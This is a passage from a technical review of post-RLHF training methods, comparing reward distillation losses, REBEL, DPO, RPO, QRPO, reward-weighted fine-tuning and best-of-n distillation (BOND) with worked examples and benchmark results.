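The two Reddit pairs from the first section have reward margins of 1.52 and 4.53. For a policy whose own margins are still zero, squared error gives losses of 2.3 and 20.5, so the second pair counts nine times as much as the first. Preference distillation gives losses of 0.22 and 0.63, so the second pair counts less than three times as much.

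Near the target, the preference loss is approximately $\tfrac12 q(1-q)$ times the squared error. The factor $q(1-q)$ is the standard statistical measure of how much information one comparison gives about a margin. It is 0.25 for a tie and 0.00005 for a margin of 10.

### How strongly each loss corrects an error

The gradient of each loss with respect to the policy's margin $m$ shows how strongly the loss changes that margin. For a reward margin $t$, the gradient is $2(m - t)$ for squared error and $\sigma(m) - \sigma(t)$ for the preference loss. DPO's gradient is $\sigma(m) - 1$ for any reward margin, as long as the label favours the same response. The table reverses the sign of these gradients, so positive numbers mean that the loss raises the margin and negative numbers mean that it lowers it.

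| Reward margin | Policy's margin | Squared error | Preference loss | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.231 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 5 | −8 | −0.262 | 0.007 |
| 10 | −5 | 30 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

For small margins, the preference loss behaves like squared error with a smaller step size, so the choice between them hardly matters. For large margins, it behaves like DPO. At a policy margin of 8 and a target of 10, squared error still has a gradient of magnitude 4, while the preference loss has a gradient close to zero because both margins imply near-certainty about the same choice. The preference loss also does little to correct an overshoot. At a policy margin of 15, its gradient has a magnitude of about 0.00005, compared with 10 for squared error.

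The preference loss has a finite target, but when the reward model is confident about a pair, the loss is so flat around that target that the KL penalty has to keep the policy's margin from growing too large. This weakens one of the main arguments for distillation, that a finite target prevents the runaway margins that Fisch and colleagues describe in DPO.

The right behaviour depends on what the scores mean. Suppose four prompts each have two equally likely responses, one with a bulleted list and one without, and the policy must change the odds of a list by the same factor on all four. The reward margins in favour of the list are −1, −1, −1 and 10. Squared error at $\beta = 1$ gives a margin of 1.75, so the policy uses a list 85% of the time, while the preference loss at $\gamma = 1$ gives a margin of −0.19, or 45%.

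Squared error gives the RLHF optimum here. The list gains enough on one prompt to outweigh small losses on the other three, and the RLHF objective depends on the average score. 85% is the better answer if the margin of 10 reflects a real difference in quality, but if the margin is a quirk of the reward model, squared error has spread the effect of one scoring mistake across every prompt. The preference loss comes closer to counting how often the list would win, which limits the damage from any single score.

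Squared error suits scores whose size is meaningful, such as the share of a program's tests that pass. The logistic function of a margin between such scores doesn't represent a probability, and multiplying all the scores by ten would change which pairs the preference loss ignores. The preference loss suits scores from a reward model trained on comparisons, because large margins between those scores are mostly extrapolation.

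### Preference distillation against REBEL, PPO and DPO

*Beyond RLHF* compares the two losses on TL;DR, with REBEL representing squared error. Both methods repeatedly sampled responses from the current policy, about a million in total, and used the same KL coefficient. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts, and each result is an average over three runs. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, preference distillation won 73.8% of comparisons, REBEL 71.0% and PPO 72.0%. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they won 83.9%, 82.5% and 82.0%, respectively.

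Preference distillation's advantage over REBEL is about twice the typical spread between runs at each size. With only three runs, this is suggestive but weak evidence. Besides the error measure, the methods also differed in their targets. REBEL's target for the change in log-ratio was equal to the reward margin, while preference distillation's target for the log-probability gap was ten times the margin. PPO reached slightly higher reward-model scores than either method, but had a lower win rate than preference distillation at both sizes.

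DPO's win rates were far lower, at 47.3% and 55.6%, but the gap is weak evidence about the loss. DPO made one pass over the fixed set of human comparisons, while the other three methods trained on newly generated responses. Its summaries were also sampled at a lower temperature (0.1 versus 0.7).

The second experiment, on general chat, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and scores from ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model. Language models judged the responses on three benchmarks. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and the other two benchmarks report win rates in percent. The table uses the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length. "Labels only" is the method with loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, which uses no reward model during policy training.

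| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 8.32 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Labels only | 8.30 | 53.2 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

Preference distillation beat REBEL on all three benchmarks, by around two points on the win-rate benchmarks. But DPO beat both methods on Arena Hard and MT-Bench, and the labels-only method did even better on Arena Hard. Using the size of the scores was not consistently better than using labels.

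The interpretation of DPO's result depends on where its training pairs came from, which *Beyond RLHF* does not specify. The paper follows the REBEL set-up, which *RLHF 101* (2024), a tutorial for the REBEL code, describes in detail. The starting model writes five responses to each prompt, ArmoRM scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. The model card for Cornell-AGI's *REBEL-Llama-3-Armo-iter_1* confirms this procedure. The tutorial notes that the same data would work for DPO. If the DPO baseline used these pairs, its labels came from ArmoRM too, and the experiment compares training on the order of two scores with training on their difference. If it used UltraFeedback's original pairs, the responses differed as well, and the comparison is weak evidence about either loss.

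The REBEL baseline is also an unusual example of squared error. Its settings multiply each reward margin by a million, so a gap of 0.01 between two scores gives a target log-ratio of 10,000. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that is 10 units of log-probability per token. A single pass over the data at a small learning rate cannot get close to that target. The weight on each pair's gradient therefore stays almost constant during training and proportional to the pair's reward margin, and it makes no difference that the target is finite. For the same gap, preference distillation with the $\gamma$ of 0.1 from the TL;DR runs has a target of 0.1. However, reusing that $\gamma$ without further tuning may have made preference distillation perform worse than it could have.

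Evaluation details can also change scores on these benchmarks by more than two points. On Arena Hard, *RLHF 101* reports 22.3 for the untrained Llama model and 34.5 after REBEL, while *Beyond RLHF* reports 26.8 and 39.8. Repeating the recipe made a larger difference than changing the loss. Cornell-AGI's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 41.8% to 48.5% after a second round, whereas preference distillation's uncorrected advantage over REBEL was 1.9 points.

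### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA had already introduced nearly the same loss, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct in 2024. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it into a general framework. RPO trains the policy so that its implicit margin matches the reward margin multiplied by a scale $\eta$. The mismatch can be measured by squared error or by the KL divergence between the corresponding preference probabilities. The Nemotron version used the KL divergence with fixed pairs. Unlike preference distillation, RPO keeps the reference model in the policy's margin, so its exact solution is still an RLHF optimum.

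DPO is a special case of the KL version: when the reward margin is infinite, $q$ is 1 and the loss reduces to $-\log p$. The KL version is therefore DPO with soft labels, which might give the first summary a probability of 82% instead of 100%.

Sun and colleagues also extend both losses to more than two responses per prompt. The KL version turns the implicit rewards and the reward scores into probabilities, like the candidate-set method in the previous section, and pushes each response up or down by the difference. For example, three responses might score 1, 2 and 0, with $\eta = 1$. At the start of training, the implicit rewards give each response a probability of one third, while the scores give 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The loss therefore pushes the second response up by 0.33, the first down by 0.09 and the third down by 0.24. The squared version pushes the second up and the third down equally,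 and leaves the first alone because its score is average. In the KL version, no push can exceed 1, however extreme the score.

Their experiments compare the losses more cleanly than the chat benchmarks do. They treated the scores of a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true measure of quality, so reward-model error played no role. The starting models were fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 prompts, the starting model generated several responses, and the highest-scoring one was paired with another chosen at random. All the methods that use fixed responses were applied to these pairs. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the trained policy's response scored higher than the starting model's, for held-out prompts from the same source and for AlpacaEval's prompts.

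| Loss | Training responses | 8B, same source | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, same source | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| KL | Fixed pairs | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared | Fixed pairs | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| KL | Four fresh | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Squared | Four fresh | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |

With fixed pairs, the KL loss beat squared error by 6 to 10 points at both sizes. This is the strongest evidence against squared error, although each 70-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. Using four fixed responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference to the results with either loss.

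DPO did about as well as the KL loss, though, and slightly better at 70 billion parameters. Even exact reward margins gave no improvement over the labels alone. The experimental design favours DPO in two ways. Its labels were never wrong, because the judge that assigned them also graded the results. The grade also included no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so larger margins hurt DPO's grade only if they lowered the reward.

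The result conflicts with that of Mao and colleagues, whose squared loss clearly beat DPO on the same responses. Their version normalised the rewards and trained on every pair among 8 or 16 responses. Many of those pairs must have been near-ties, which DPO pushes apart as strongly as any other pair. Reward margins should matter more in such data than when one response in each pair is always the best of several, because then the label alone probably carries most of the useful information.

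With fresh responses, the squared loss has the same gradient as RLOO, an existing policy-gradient method. The KL loss again did better, especially at 70 billion parameters. With the KL loss, reward rose faster and the model diverged more slowly from the reference model, while training with the squared loss collapsed partway through one plotted run. But the choice of loss mattered much less than the quality of the scores. When Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the two losses performed about equally, with win rates of 52% to 59%.

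Sun and colleagues recommend the KL version for both fixed and fresh responses. NVIDIA's own practice has varied: for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, it used RLOO.

### Combining reward distillation with preference labels

A model can also learn from scores and labels together. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) propose direct reward distillation and policy-optimization (DRDO) for pairs on which people have no clear preference. Such pairs are common. In about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined, the two responses had equal scores.

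DRDO adds a small reward head to the policy, which then outputs both next-token probabilities and its own score $\hat s(x,y)$ for a response. With $r$ for the score from a separately trained reward model, the loss for a pair is

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - [\hat s(x,y_1) - \hat s(x,y_2)]\big)^2 - \alpha(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The first term has the same form as squared-error distillation, but it trains the new head's scores instead of the policy's log-probabilities. Rewards can therefore affect the text only by changing the layers that the scores and log-probabilities share. The second term trains the log-probabilities on human labels. Here $p_w = \sigma(\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x))$ is the policy's confidence in the winner, and $\gamma$ is a different parameter from the power in preference distillation. At $\gamma = 2$, the weight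 $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ is 0.25 when $p_w = 0.5$ and 0.01 when $p_w = 0.9$. DRDO uses no reference model.

The weight is meant to ensure that the policy continues to learn from ambiguous pairs. But $p_w$ measures the policy's uncertainty, and the people who labelled the pair may have been uncertain too. If two responses are equally good, the label is random, and the second term keeps raising the probability of whichever response was labelled the winner. Distilling the reward margin into the log-probabilities would give a target of zero for that pair and leave the odds between the responses as they were in the reference model.

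Nath and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR and tested them on news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRDO's summaries beat DPO's in 81% of comparisons and e-DPO's in 78%, where e-DPO is the ensemble version of distillation from Fisch and colleagues. These margins are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which human-written summaries beat DRDO's 53% of the time and DPO's 59%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, those figures imply that DRDO should beat DPO only about 56% of the time. Something other than general quality must have influenced the judge in at least one of the tests.

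Training on ambiguous data did not increase DRDO's advantage over DPO either. DRDO won 80% of comparisons after training on pairs with low labeller confidence and similar wording, and 79% after training on clear-cut pairs. In an ablation with 40 prompts, the full method beat a version without the reward term 85% to 15% and a version without the preference term 90% to 10%. The second result is unsurprising because the reward term alone never trains the policy's log-probabilities directly.

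### Giving each response its own target

All the distillation losses above compare responses to the same prompt to cancel the unknown sum $Z(x)$. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), a method from 2025, changes the reward so that $Z(x)$ is known.

The sum is an average over the reference model's responses, $Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}]$, so it depends only on how the rewards of those responses are distributed. QRPO replaces each reward with its quantile, $u(x,y)$, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. A response better than 90% of them gets 0.9. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and

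$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1).$$

The formula for the best policy then gives a target for a single response, and the loss is

$$\Big(u(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203. The target probability is ten times the original for the reference model's best response and 7% of the original for a median response. Only responses above the 77th percentile should become more likely.

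Giving each response its own target prevents a failure that pairwise losses allow. In the previous section's example, a policy trained only on the pair A and B could give 97% of its probability to C, the worst response. With $Z$ known, the targets for A and B would be 36% and 59%, leaving 5% for C. QRPO can also learn from a prompt with a single training response.

However, developers have to estimate the quantiles. They can do this before training by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them, but with 20 samples per prompt, the estimates can only change in steps of 0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, each step changes the target log-ratio by 0.5, which changes the target probability by a factor of 1.6.

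QRPO also discards the size of reward differences. This prevents extreme scores from dominating training, but it can magnify small differences, as can the normalisation in value-based calibration.

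## Using the reward model to select or weight training responses

All the losses so far turn scores into targets for the policy's log-probabilities. Developers can also use the scores to choose which responses the policy imitates. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and fine-tune the policy with the ordinary loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, either on only the best response or on all of them, giving higher-scoring responses larger weights.

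### Weighting responses by reward

If developers could sample from the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$, they would only need to fine-tune the policy on the samples. This would minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log \pi^*(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log \pi(y \mid x)],$$

because the first term does not depend on the policy and the second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. This quantity is the forward KL divergence. Maximising the RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

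Sampling from $\pi^*$ is impractical, but importance sampling gives the same average using the reference model's responses. Each response gets a weight equal to its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model. The closed-form optimum makes this ratio simple:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

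*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) both derive this loss. In the earlier three-response example, ten samples from the reference model might contain A five times, B three times and C twice. At $\beta = 1$, each sample's weight is proportional to 2.72 for A, 7.39 for B and 1 for C. Across the ten samples, A therefore carries 36% of the total weight, B 59% and C 5%, which match the optimal probabilities.

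$Z(x)$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so developers can estimate it by sampling several responses to each prompt and dividing each response's weight by the sum of the weights. Fan drops $Z(x)$ because it is constant for a single prompt, but it varies between prompts. Without it, if the scores for one prompt were all 3 points higher than for another, the first prompt would count about 20 times as much at $\beta = 1$. Such shifts are arbitrary because the reward model's training loss does not constrain them.

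Du and colleagues instead estimate $Z(x)$ by scoring the other responses in the batch, which answer other prompts, and multiplying each term by the response's reference probability. An answer to another prompt has almost no reference probability, so the response's own term usually dominates the estimate. As written, the formula then cancels most of the reward out of the weight. Their policies still scored 7.16% higher than DPO's on average for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the reward weighting.

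### A few samples dominate

Suppose four sampled responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $\beta = 1$. The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The highest-reward response has almost two thirds of the weight because each extra point of reward multiplies the weight by 2.72.

A standard measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 2.1 here, so the four weighted samples are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best response has 86% of the weight and the effective sample size is 1.3. More samples help only while $\beta$ is large. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a thousand samples are equivalent to about 370 at $\beta = 1$ and 18 at $\beta = 0.5$. At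 $\beta = 0.25$, the same formula gives about one ten-thousandth of a sample, so the estimate is useless.

At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used for PPO, each additional point of reward multiplies a sample's weight by 485 million. The best of the four samples then has essentially all the weight, so the policy learns to imitate it. Lowering $\beta$ further moves the RLHF optimum farther from the reference model but has almost no effect on the trained policy, because the number of samples now limits how far the policy can move.

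Fan compared several such methods on Qwen3 models with matched budgets. Reward-weighted fine-tuning did about as well as standard baselines. Methods that used the same kind of reward signal made almost identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but their updates diverged when coverage got worse. Fan's theory implies that supervised fine-tuning has to come first in practice, since weighting can only amplify good responses that the reference model already produces.

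### When the policy cannot match the target

Forward and reverse KL lead to different policies if no available policy equals $\pi^*$. The previous sections used a policy that can change A's probability but must keep the odds between B and C at 3 to 2. Minimising the forward KL gives A its optimal probability of 0.36 and leaves 0.38 for B and 0.26 for C. Minimising the reverse KL gives A a probability of 0.45. The forward solution has the higher average score (1.13 against 1.11), but after the KL penalty its RLHF objective is 1.09, below both the reference model's 1.10 and the reverse solution's 1.105.

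Weighted likelihood can make the RLHF objective worse even with perfect scores and unlimited samples. Training with it pushes the policy to give a reasonable probability to every response that is likely under $\pi^*$, and a restricted policy may have to raise the probability of bad responses along with good ones to do so. Reverse KL instead penalises the policy for the responses it would generate.

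### Why the reference model matters for forward KL

*Beyond RLHF* considers forward KL in an appendix and calls it intractable. Its target distribution is $\tilde\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$, which has no reference-model factor. Estimating the divergence directly requires samples from $\tilde\pi$, which the reward model cannot generate. The paper also considers sampling from the policy and weighting each response by $\tilde\pi(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, but normalising $\tilde\pi$ requires a sum over all responses.

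The RLHF target avoids the first problem because it reweights a model that developers can sample from. Its normaliser is an average over that model's responses, so developers can estimate it from the same samples.

In principle, the same method works for $\tilde\pi$. With samples from the reference model, the weights would be proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and dividing by their sum would again remove the normaliser. But the weights would vary enormously. If two summaries had the same score but log-probabilities of −30 and −40 under the reference model, the second would get 22,000 times the weight of the first because it is less likely. With the RLHF target, the factor $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and the weights vary only through $e^{r/\beta}$, but even this variation is large enough to make the estimate unreliable at the values of $\beta$ that developers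 often use.

### Reward-ranked fine-tuning

Training on the best response alone avoids choosing weights. *RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, made this a general method that samples responses, fine-tunes on those with the highest rewards, and repeats with the new policy. Generation and training are separate steps, so the method needs less GPU memory than PPO, and developers can inspect the selected responses to check whether the reward model gives high scores to the wrong things. *RAFT* describes the method as learning repeatedly from best-of-$K$ policies.

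### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't require training the policy, but generating each answer takes $n$ times as much compute. Best-of-$n$ distillation trains the policy to produce such responses in a single try, which moves the extra compute from inference to training.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the distribution that the policy should imitate. Assume that no two responses have the same score. Let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the probability that a random reference response scores no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Sampling returns $y$ if all $n$ responses score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so

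$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = p_{\le}(y)^n - p_{<}(y)^n \approx n\,u^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $u$ is the response's quantile, as in QRPO, and the approximation holds when each response is very unlikely. At $n = 4$, the reference model's best responses become four times as likely, median responses half as likely, and responses at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely.

The same approximation gives the KL divergence from the reference model. The quantile of a best-of-$n$ response has density $n v^{n-1}$ between 0 and 1, and the ratio of the two probabilities is $n v^{n-1}$ as well, so

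$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound for real language models, whose responses have nonzero probabilities. The bound is 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 1.84 for $n = 16$, whatever the reward model. The selected response scores higher than a fresh reference response under the same reward model with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for $n = 4$ and 94% for $n = 16$.

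These divergences are small compared with those in the TL;DR experiments of *Beyond RLHF*, where the 2.8-billion-parameter model ended at a divergence of 25 when trained with PPO and 28 when trained with preference distillation. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need about 200 billion samples per prompt for its bound to reach 25.

Best-of-$n$ does, however, achieve a high average score for its small divergence. In the three-response example, best-of-4 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.239, 0.760 and 0.002, with an average score of 1.758 and a divergence of 0.52. The RLHF optimum with the same divergence has an average score of 1.764, the highest any policy can reach at that divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the two distributions become close as responses grow longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited number of earlier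 ones and that the reward splits into local parts. The second assumption is doubtful for a reward such as the overall quality of a summary.

Whether best-of-$n$ is a good target also depends on how success is measured. Earlier theoretical work found it suboptimal for the average true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses the win rate instead, and shows that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is statistically and computationally optimal under mild conditions on the reference and reward models. Win rate depends only on which response is better, not by how much, so a method that uses only the ranking loses less by this measure.

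### BOND

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-$n$ maximises the usual RLHF objective when the reward is $\log u$, up to a small correction, and the KL coefficient is $1/(n-1)$. Choosing $n$ therefore plays the same role as choosing $\beta$. The logarithm makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to this reward, compared with 0.7 for moving from the median to the top.

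BOND trains the policy to match $\pi_n$ with a mixture of forward and reverse KL, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_n).$$

The forward part is plain fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ samples. The reverse part is an average over the policy's own responses, and its gradient is a policy gradient with the quantile-based reward. So BOND is partly a reinforcement learning method whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, even though its target comes from selection.

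Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward model measured whether the article supported the summary. With $n = 8$, they compared $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 and 1, using 16 reference samples per prompt to estimate quantiles. The equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the reward quantiles about as much as reverse KL alone. Forward KL alone, the purely supervised version of best-of-$n$ distillation, raised the quantiles less. The pattern was the same with $n = 4$ and $n = 16$.

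Large values of $n$ take a lot of compute, because each training response requires $n$ samples. BOND avoids this by repeating small steps. Taking the best of two responses, each of which is already the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. A policy that learns to imitate the best of two can therefore be the starting point for another round, and ten rounds of perfect imitation would match the best of 1,024. At this rate, 38 rounds would reach the divergence of 25 that would otherwise take 200 billion samples.

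On XSum, ordinary BOND with $n = 4$, 8 or 16 stopped improving, soonest with $n = 4$. The iterated version with $n = 2$ or 4 updated its starting point every 1,000 steps and kept improving. Both versions reached about the same reward at each level of divergence, so the iterated version's advantage was that sampling took less compute and $n$ didn't have to be fixed in advance.

The practical algorithm, J-BOND, uses three samples per prompt. One comes from the current policy and two come from the anchor, a copy of the policy whose weights move a small fraction of the way towards the current policy's after each step. The supervised part trains on the better of the two anchor responses. For the policy-gradient part, the policy's response gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected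 reward is $-\tfrac14\log 16 = \log 0.5$, the log of its quantile. J-BOND can add a further KL penalty for distance from the anchor.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than REINFORCE at all four KL coefficients they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1). Moving the anchor by 2% at each step also kept divergence much lower, for the same reward, than replacing it every 50 steps. The reward model used for training also graded these runs, so the results show how efficiently J-BOND raises that score but are weaker evidence of whether people would prefer its responses.

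### Use in released models

In 2024, Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train the open-weight models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on improved versions of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies. Google DeepMind used this approach for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and combined it with knowledge distillation from a larger model. The rewards included human feedback, the results of running code and correct answers to mathematics problems.

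The evidence that later models use BOND is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers, but does not mention BOND. The method may still be in use, possibly with major changes. None of these reports isolates BOND's contribution to the finished model.

*Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026) applies best-of-$n$ distillation to recommendation systems and argues that a fixed best-of-$n$ target limits how far the policy can improve. Its method, BLADE, re-estimates the target as the policy changes, much as BOND's moving anchor does.

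### Selection compared with margin matching

Exponential weighting and margin matching have the same target. In the four-sample example, the weights of neighbouring responses differ by a factor of $e$, the ratio that a reward margin of 1 requires at $\beta = 1$ when the reference probabilities are equal. The two methods differ in how they move the policy towards this target. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the log-probability of each response at the start of training. The squared loss is averaged over the six possible pairs.

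| Reward | Best of four | Exponential weights | Squared margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.00 |

Selecting the best response discards the size of the margins. If the four rewards were 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, best-of-four training would favor the top response as strongly as if it had won by a large margin. Exponential weights would all be about 0.25, and the squared loss would barely change the policy.

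Neither selection nor positive weighting directly lowers the probability of a bad response. That probability falls only because other responses gain, and best-of-four training treats a response that scored 0 exactly like one that the model never sampled. Giving bad responses negative weights is dangerous, as Du and colleagues point out, because the loss then keeps falling without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. Margin matching can lower a response's probability safely because it stops doing so when the margin reaches its target. Some versions of best-of-$n$ distillation add a training signal against bad responses by running DPO on pairs of the best and worst samples, but this brings back DPO's unbounded margins.

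Likelihood training also prevents the earlier failure, in which training on pairs that compare only A with B could leave C with 97% of the probability. When the model is trained by maximum likelihood on samples of A and B, shifting probability to C makes both samples less likely and raises the loss. However, this also discourages good responses that are missing from the data.

Margin matching uses more of each batch of samples. Sixteen responses to a prompt give 120 pairs, while best-of-16 training keeps only one response. But selection trains on a single response per example, and developers can run it with any code that supports ordinary fine-tuning.

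The source of the responses also matters more for weighting than for margin matching. The weights $e^{r/\beta}$ are correct only for samples from the reference model. If the responses come from people or another model, the same loss trains the policy towards a reweighted version of that source's distribution. Du and colleagues derive their loss for reference-model samples but train on OffsetBias, an existing preference dataset, so their policy's target is not necessarily the RLHF optimum. Margin matching has the same exact solution whoever wrote the responses, as long as the pairs cover every response the policy might produce.

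## Fixed responses, fresh responses and whether this is still reinforcement learning

Responses collected before training rarely cover everything the policy might generate, so REBEL samples new pairs of responses from the policy as it changes. This makes REBEL the hardest method to reconcile with the claim that reward distillation works without reinforcement learning.

### REBEL's training loop

Gao and colleagues train in rounds. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$. For each prompt, the code samples one response $y$ from $\pi_t$ and a second response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be a fixed dataset or $\pi_t$ itself. The reward model scores both responses, and gradient descent then looks for the policy that minimises

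$$\sum_{(x,y,y')}\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

The result becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, and the next round starts with new responses.

This is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$ and the latest policy in place of the reference model. Because each round uses the latest policy as its comparison point, the changes accumulate. A perfect fit multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C scored 1, 2 and 0. With $\eta = 1$, the first round gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, which is the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$. The second round gives 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, and the third 0.08, 0.92 and 0.002. With no other penalty, the probability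 of B approaches 1 unless developers stop the training.

Developers can prevent this by subtracting the usual penalty, $\beta \log[\pi_t(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, from each score before the regression. If each round fits the regression exactly, the policy then approaches the RLHF optimum for that $\beta$, closing a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the remaining gap in log-ratios per round. That fraction is 5% with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the values *Beyond RLHF* used for REBEL on TL;DR.

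Gao and colleagues compare each round with the latest policy to keep the steps small. They argue that if every update refers only to the initial model, successive policies can move back and forth around it, and it is hard to prove that they improve. This objection applies only to repeated training. Mao and colleagues' value-based calibration does refer to the initial model, but they trained on a single fixed set of responses.

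### What makes a method reinforcement learning

Two papers give opposite labels to nearly the same procedure. Gao and colleagues call REBEL a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Beyond RLHF* lists preference distillation, which it presents as REBEL's counterpart, as needing no reinforcement learning. In its TL;DR experiments, preference distillation ran on code based on REBEL's and trained on new responses from the current policy.

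The disagreement is partly about what "reinforcement learning" means. The term can refer to training on fresh responses, to a policy-gradient estimator or to a value network, and a method can use one of these without the others.

REBEL trains on fresh responses, so changing the weights changes the next round's data. The first section used this property to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised training. Developers must also generate text and run the reward model throughout training. REBEL has no value network, because the score of the second response serves as the baseline for the first.

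Whether REBEL uses a policy gradient is harder to settle. At the start of a round, $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$, so both log-ratios are zero and the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\frac{2}{\eta}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\big[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x)\big].$$

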